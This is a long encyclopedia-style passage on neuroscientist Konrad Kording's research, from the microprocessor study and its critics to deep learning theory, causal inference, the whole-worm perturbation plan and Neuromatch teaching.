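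In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. Jonas said of the processor in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level". A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out the wiring of 3,510 transistors. Their simulation reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a complete connectome and a complete, noise-free neural recording.

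Jonas and Kording would count the methods as successful if they led towards the kind of explanation that engineering students can give of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from its registers (small internal stores) to an arithmetic unit that adds them. Students can explain how transistors make up logic gates, how gates make up adders, and how adders serve the whole cycle.

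They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody could play the games because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick, so the chip only started each one up.

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip's transistors one at a time, forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

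| Result of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

Some of the 186 transistors are necessary for *Donkey Kong* but for neither of the other games. They belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and *Donkey Kong* happens to depend on them during start-up in a way that the other games do not. A neuroscientist might well call them *Donkey Kong* transistors, although no transistor on the chip represents anything in the game. A fourth game would probably give a different list.

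Jonas and Kording applied their earlier algorithm for finding cell types to the wiring of the region around three registers. The algorithm separated transistors that hold a state from those that mostly invert a signal, and identified a group that controls the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups do differ in how the transistors are used, but all the transistors are physically of one type, and the grouping does not explain what the registers are for.

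To measure tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and related its spike rate to the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with simple curves and some with complicated ones. None of the five examples they displayed has a direct role in setting brightness, and the tuning of these transistors probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

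**Correlations and rhythms.** Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. Researchers have found the same combination in neurons and taken it as a clue to how neurons interact. Averaging the activity over patches of the chip gave signals that resembled local field potentials recorded from brains, with different rhythms in different regions. Jonas and Kording had expected the chip's frequencies to be much more sharply peaked. The rhythms are by-products of the computation, and an engineer would not use them to explain it.

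**Granger causality** tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal beyond what that second signal's own past allows. Applied to five regions of the chip, it correctly identified the decoder's influence on the status bits and the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told which results were correct.

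Finally, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors and summarised the activity as combinations of six underlying signals. One followed the clock and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory, which would count as a good result in a brain study. But they had chosen six by hand because it was the easiest number to interpret, and they compared the results with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Even with that help, they learned only that the chip has a clock and uses memory.

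The results were mostly real patterns, and several resembled published findings about brains. Jonas and Kording judged them uninformative because none revealed the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, or the hierarchy of parts that carries it out. They concluded that more data would not solve the problem. This was awkward for a field that was planning ever larger recordings, and for Kording, who had an NIH grant to make one. They still saw some use in connectomics, because the simulation required the chip's wiring diagram. They also acknowledged that a better experiment could have helped. The lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. To that extent, the study is evidence against using these methods to study complicated behaviour, as well as against the methods themselves.

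### "A brain is not a chip"

Jonas and Kording posted the first version of the microprocessor paper in May 2016, and it drew wide attention before the journal published it. John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Rutt in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that it had caused a "huge uproar" among neuroscientists. Krakauer agreed with the paper. On this view, a connectome is a library that can help produce an explanation only once a researcher has a hypothesis about the behaviour.

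Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains than on the microprocessor. The obvious objection is that the two are different, and they listed many of the differences. Neurons are noisy and slow, work massively in parallel, and have far more inputs than a transistor. But most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic, it has one type of part, and experimenters can do anything they like to it.

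*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist who writes as vigji, explains why that inference is too quick. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so people design transistors without thinking about games, and a game should run regardless of how the transistors work. This makes it nearly pointless to correlate transistors with what is on the screen. In the brain, evolution, development and learning instead changed the parts gradually according to how well the whole performed, which may be why single neurons and small areas so often correspond to things in the world, such as faces. Artificial neural networks also learn by gradual adjustment, and researchers who study them with similar methods find units that they can interpret and use to steer the network.

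This is a better objection than a list of differences because it predicts where the methods should fail and where they should work. It seriously weakens the claim that the methods should do no better on brains. But vigji grants that the successes fall well short of the full mechanical account that Jonas and Kording had set as the standard. False positives also remain a problem, because a lesion study alone cannot tell a face area from a *Donkey Kong* transistor, even if neurons are more likely than transistors to have a meaningful role.

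Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a separate doubt about whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it does not, the kind of satisfying explanation used as the standard in the chip study may not exist for brains, whatever methods people use.

### Later tests on the same chip

Jonas and Kording had hoped that the processor would become a test bed for new methods, and Kording used it that way after moving to Penn. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording established the true causal links by disturbing simulated transistors one at a time and noting which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a neural network to recognise cause and effect from undisturbed recordings of half the transistors, and tested it on the other half.

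On *Donkey Kong* the network reached an average precision of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.13 for both Granger causality and plain correlation. It did about as well on the other two games without further training. The network still made many errors, and it needed thousands of known causal links to learn from. Neuroscientists would have to obtain those links from real brains by stimulating neurons one at a time. The study also gave a new reason for caution about wiring diagrams, because transistor 452 influenced a large part of the chip at one moment and only a few transistors at another, although the wiring had not changed.

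Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, extends the argument to artificial networks, contending that research on the inner workings of language models repeats the mistake of the chip study by looking for correlations without a theory of what the parts are for. Seol offers no new experiment and argues partly from size that if 3,510 transistors are hard to interpret, 175 billion parameters must be hopeless. vigji's point about learning applies here too, because a larger system that learned may be easier to interpret than a small one that engineers built in layers.

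In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. They used ten simulated systems with known explanations, including the 6502 and a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) whose program they had chosen in advance. They also made broken explanations for each system, then checked which scoring methods could tell the good explanations from the broken ones.

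Scores based on matching outputs, correlations or similar internal patterns were unreliable. The scores that worked were based on intervening on the system. If an explanation contains a variable such as "the number in this register", the experimenter changes that variable in the explanation, makes the corresponding change in the transistors, and checks whether both lead to the same result. For the best scores, the experimenter also disturbed the parts that the explanation left out, to check that they made no difference. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation.

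This supports Jonas and Kording's complaint about correlations, and it gives researchers a way to catch mistakes like the *Donkey Kong* transistor. But Méloux and colleagues wrote the correct explanations by hand before testing them. Jonas and Kording had asked whether neuroscientists could find the correct explanation, and the test helps only after someone has proposed it.

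## Deep learning, causality and open teaching at Penn, 2017 to 2026

Kording moved to Philadelphia in 2017, recruited through Penn's PIK programme. Amy Gutmann, then Penn's president, had set up the programme in 2005 to recruit people whose work crosses disciplines. In Penn's profile of Kording, she mentioned that his research could help patients with movement disorders, but his best-known work at Penn has mostly been about learning and causality.

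Kording is the Nathan Mossell University Penn Integrates Knowledge Professor of bioengineering and neuroscience, according to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has hosted several of his talks. As of 2026 he also co-directs Learning in Machines & Brains, a programme at the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

### Objectives, learning rules and architectures

After the microprocessor study, Kording needed to say what neuroscientists should look for instead. He had started on an answer while still in Chicago. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, put forward three hypotheses:

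1. The brain optimises objectives. An objective is a rule that scores how well a network is doing, and a loss function is one kind. Neurons change so that the score improves.
2. Different brain areas have different objectives, and these change as the animal grows up.
3. Learning happens within structures that suit particular problems, such as circuits with many loops for short-term memory.

The second hypothesis is the least familiar. A baby might start with a crude inborn rule that two dots above a line make a face. The faces it finds could then train a better detector, and that detector could learn to read expressions. Each stage of learning supplies the teaching signal for the next, so nobody has to label the faces or expressions.

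Marblestone and colleagues argued that the brain can assign credit through many layers of neurons and has mechanisms that determine which objectives it optimises. This claim is narrower than saying that the brain optimises something. They acknowledged that almost any process can count as optimisation if one picks the objective afterwards, and noted that physicists describe even the laws of motion as minimising something.

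They insisted on credit assignment because simpler ways of training a large network are slow. Suppose a network has a million weights. The simplest way to improve it is to change one weight slightly, run the network, keep the change if the result is better, and go on to the next. Trying every weight once takes a million runs. Changing all the weights together saves runs, but it makes the effect of each weight hard to separate from the effects of the others, and overall the two methods learn at about the same rate. Changing the activity of neurons works better, since the noise then grows with the number of neurons rather than the much larger number of synapses. Backpropagation finds how every weight affects the error on a given example in just one forward pass and one backward pass. Marblestone and colleagues thought the brain must have something comparably efficient, and they listed several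 ways in which real circuits might approximate backpropagation. Some of these use separate compartments within a neuron, as Kording's two-site model had done in 2001.

Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and some thirty colleagues, with Kording as last author, turned these ideas into a programme for the field in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). An engineer who builds a neural network chooses an objective, a learning rule and an architecture, and training then sets the connection weights. Richards and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should describe brains in the same three terms, instead of cataloguing what individual neurons respond to.

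*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), a shorter paper from the same year, gives the clearest reasons for preferring such a description. It points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Anyone can inspect the trained network's millions of weights, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

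They explained the difference in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. For Go, nobody has found a short list of rules that works, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter a great deal. Object recognition is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any simpler principle, so a network has to learn them from the world and store them in its weights.

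Human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, too few to specify each of the brain's synapses, which number on the order of 10¹⁴. The inborn part of a brain must therefore be much simpler than the mature brain. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before they ask how it works.

Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, like temperature and pressure, which summarise a gas without listing its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording replied that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas every neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

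This is a strong argument against expecting a short description that also performs the task, but a weaker one against partial descriptions, which are often all a doctor or an experimenter needs. The argument also doesn't fully support the advice. Engineers understand a network's training code because they wrote it, but neuroscientists would have to discover the brain's learning rule from the outside, and even a short rule can be very hard to find.

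### Neuroscience as a guide for AI

Those papers mostly apply ideas from AI to brains. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) argued for applying ideas from neuroscience to AI. Kording was one of 27 authors, along with deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

They proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the embodied version, a robot or simulated animal has to behave indistinguishably from the real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They reasoned that perception and movement have been evolving for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought is recent, so once machines could match animals, the remaining step to human intelligence should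 be fairly small.

AI has not developed in that order. Language models became good at abstract tasks without first acquiring a squirrel's physical skills. The 2023 paper's remark that they struggle with basic causal reasoning quickly became outdated.

A more general objection is that AI owes little to neuroscience. Murray argues in *The promise of NeuroAI* that engineers solve the hard problems and neuroscientists then use the results. Even supporters of NeuroAI concede part of this. Marblestone and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many major developments in machine learning came from the mathematics of optimisation and had little obvious connection to neuroscience. Anthony Zador, the first author of the 2023 paper, told Middlebrooks (2024) on a podcast that transformers are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", because they so little resemble anything expected in a brain.

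Zador and colleagues replied that convolutional networks drew on Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual system, and that reinforcement learning drew on research into how animals learn, though they admitted that the borrowed findings are often decades old. They also responded to the saying that engineers do not study birds to build better planes. Airlines don't need bird-level flight, they argued, but anyone who wanted a machine to fly through a dense forest and land on a branch would do well to study birds.

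That is a fair argument that neuroscience is useful for machines that need animal-like abilities, but it leaves open whether studying animals is the quickest way to build them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, still describes the two fields as "only loosely interconnected". It identifies three gaps in AI that neuroscience could help to close: interaction with the physical world, brittle learning, and wasteful use of energy and data. But Murray's objection hardly applies to the papers of 2016 and 2019, because they mainly proposed that neuroscientists should learn from engineers.

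### How much a brain computes

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, interviewed Kording in September 2019 about how much computing power would be enough to match human performance. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019) summarises several methods he suggested for estimating this.

The most straightforward way is to count spikes arriving at synapses. With 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ synapses each and about 10 spikes a second,

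10¹¹ × 10³ × 10 = 10¹⁵ multiplications per second,

if each neuron only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. Real neurons are much less linear than that. If each one is more like a small three-layer network with its own internal learning, Kording added a factor of about 10⁵, which gives 10²⁰. He also suggested a route to a low figure. Roughly half of the brain deals with vision, and computers can already do much of what vision requires with modest hardware, so perhaps the other half is not especially hard either. The estimates differed by something like ten orders of magnitude, and he did not know where in that range the brain lies.

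He suspected that predicting when a neuron fires would require dividing it into pieces about ten microns long, hundreds or even thousands per neuron. He based this on credit assignment. If the brain can signal to a synapse how to change so that the neuron's output improves, the same signal could also adjust the ion channels, the pores in the cell membrane that shape the neuron's electrical responses. A neuron has many more ion channels than synapses, so it would have far more adjustable parts than most models include. Kording acknowledged that current techniques are very bad at measuring such changes. His argument also assumes a precise teaching signal, which is still disputed.

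The high figure applies to copying what goes on inside neurons. Kording pointed out that matching a person's performance on a task may be much easier, as it was with chess. His was one of more than 30 expert opinions that Open Philanthropy gathered for a longer report comparing four methods of making such estimates.

### Causes without randomisation

According to Kording Lab's timeline, much of his group had become interested in causality by 2019. Their interest was in causal identification, not the perceptual causal inference he had studied at MIT. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups otherwise differ only by chance. Outside trials, doctors usually treat the people most at risk, so a good drug can look harmful.

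Economists have long worked on this problem. In *Quasi-experimental causality in neuroscience and behavioural research* (2018), the Penn economist Ioana Marinescu, Patrick Lawlor and Kording introduced several of their methods to neuroscientists and psychologists. One of them, regression discontinuity, uses arbitrary thresholds.

Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to everyone whose blood pressure is 140 or higher. Let the five-year risk of a stroke without the drug be 5% at 140, rising by 0.2 percentage points for each additional unit of pressure, and let the drug lower the risk by 2 points. The researcher knows none of this and sees only who had a stroke:

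| Patients | Average pressure | Drug | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone below 140 | 125 | No | 2% |
| Everyone at 140 or above | 160 | Yes | 7% |
| Just below 140 | about 140 | No | 5% |
| Just above 140 | about 140 | Yes | 3% |

A comparison of the first two groups suggests that the drug adds 5 points of risk. But whether someone measures 139 or 141 on a given day is largely chance, so the last two groups are nearly as comparable as the groups in a trial, and they reveal the true effect of −2 points. Formally, if Y is the outcome, X the measurement and c the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

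τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x],

the average outcome just above the threshold minus the average just below it.

Doctors do not always follow the rule. If the share of patients on the drug rises only from 20% to 70% at the threshold, the risk drops by 1 point. Dividing that drop by the 50-point rise in treatment gives the drug's 2-point effect on the patients whose treatment depended on the threshold.

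The method fails if something else changes at 140, or if doctors round up a reading of 139 for patients they are worried about. It also uses only a small part of the data, and its answer may not hold for someone with a pressure of 180.

Benjamin Lansdell and Kording noticed that neurons have thresholds too. A neuron spikes when its input exceeds a certain level, so occasions when the input only just reaches that level should closely resemble those when it just misses. In *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning* (2023), they proposed that a neuron could estimate its own causal effect on reward by comparing the reward that follows in the two cases. Neurons with shared inputs tend to fire together, so a neuron that contributes nothing will often be active when reward arrives, and a rule based on correlation would wrongly give it credit. The comparison at the threshold removes most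 of that bias. But it relies on a single reward signal for the whole network, so it should suffer from the same sort of noise as the nudging methods Marblestone and colleagues had found too slow for large networks. Lansdell and Kording demonstrated the idea in simulations, which leaves open whether real synapses work like this.

### Perturbing every neuron in a worm

Most recordings of neurons are also observational data. If neuron C drives both A and B, A's activity will predict B's even though A does nothing to B. In *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Kording called the problem of estimating neurons' influences on each other from their activity "generally ill-posed", because very different sets of influences can fit the same recording. Stimulating A and recording B's response would show whether A affects B.

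Researchers can't do that for every neuron in most animals. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, which researchers can identify individually from one worm to the next. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing it in this worm. Kording was the last author, and George Church and Ed Boyden, who had worked with him on the DNA recorder, also took part.

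Biologists have had most of the worm's connectome since 1986, but it does not give the strength or timing of the connections, and it predicts the neurons' joint activity poorly. OpenWorm, an earlier project, built a detailed simulation of the worm's body and muscles. Haspel and colleagues praised the project but concluded that it had lacked the right data. They wanted an input-output function for each neuron, a rule that gives its activity for any activity of the cells that influence it. Engineers can simulate a microprocessor because they know the equivalent rule for a transistor.

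In the proposed experiment, geneticists would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch. Fine channels would bring ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope. A flash would activate whichever neurons carried the switch, while a fluorescent calcium indicator showed the responses of all the others about ten times a second. A colour code built into the worms would identify the neurons. One setup could process about 50,000 worms a year. Haspel and colleagues considered this clearly enough to measure at least the effects of all pairwise stimulations, which they put at about 90,000.

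If each neuron had a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the switch, the switch would appear in that neuron in about 333 of the 50,000 worms, which is plenty for measuring what the neuron does alone. But any two given neurons would carry it together in only about two worms, and about one pair in nine would never occur. These combinations matter because neurons combine their inputs nonlinearly. More setups would help, as would choosing the neurons deliberately, but there are millions of triples and larger groups, and a model would have to infer the effects of most of them.

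The plan also leaves out slow processes such as learning, because the recordings last only minutes. Paralysed worms may respond differently from moving ones, and Haspel and colleagues suggested checking the finished model against existing recordings of freely moving worms.

Kording had argued in 2019 for studying learning rules instead of trained networks, but he now wanted to measure every neuron in the worm in detail. The worm is a special case because its nervous system is small and its neurons are largely the same from one animal to the next, so much less of what that system contains has to be learned from the world. Simulating it is also a more modest goal than finding the kind of short explanation that Lillicrap and Kording had thought out of reach.

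Boyden and Kording restated the plan in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter in October 2025. By then other researchers had stimulated single neurons while imaging the rest of the worm's nervous system, but the datasets were still too small for a whole-worm model. The data on activity, wiring and molecules also came from different animals, and Boyden and Kording wanted to collect all three from the same worms. An experimenter could test the resulting model by removing an ion channel from both the model and a living worm, then checking whether both change in the same way.

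A study from the University of Washington has since shown why such tests are necessary. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and two colleagues (2026) connected the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fruit fly. The worm network received signals from the fly's body. A second, artificial network, trained by reinforcement learning to imitate real flies, translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although the team described the combination of worm network and fly body as biologically meaningless. Reviewers for *eLife* judged the evidence for the basic point solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

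With enough training, then, the translating network can make up for a brain that belongs to another animal, so realistic behaviour is weak evidence that the neural part of a model is right. This is a problem for anyone who combines a connectome with a body and fits whatever is missing. It is less of a problem for Haspel and colleagues, who wanted to measure the neurons' functions by perturbation because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. They also required simulated worms to react to any stimulation as real worms do. A worm model that got its behaviour right by the wrong means should fail that test, but a sphinx cannot be tested this way because there is no real animal to compare it with.

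### Neuromatch and Community for Rigor

Kording co-founded Neuromatch in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic had closed conferences and summer schools. It ran online conferences that drew more than 4,000 people, and the third conference had about 1,000 talks. Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school in computational neuroscience, opened the same year. Neuromatch also obtained a US government licence to teach students in Iran, whom American sanctions would otherwise have excluded.

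Kording's lab reports that Neuromatch Academy trained 8,000 people in its first year, with about 200 paid teaching assistants. That is 40 students per assistant, so the figure probably includes people who followed the lectures and exercises on their own. The University of Pennsylvania credits Kording with training over 10,000 students in more than 100 countries through Neuromatch. Since the school has run for several years, the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the lab and the university counted different things.

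Kording leads the NIH-funded Community for Rigor, which develops teaching materials about biases in research and how to avoid them. His own group has searched millions of papers for images that scientists had improperly reused. In medicine, he helps clinicians check whether machine-learning tools are valid and useful for patients. One current project uses video to assess infants' development. For a 2025 study on the early signs of cerebral palsy, Segado, Kording and three colleagues registered their method in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis happens to look most accurate.
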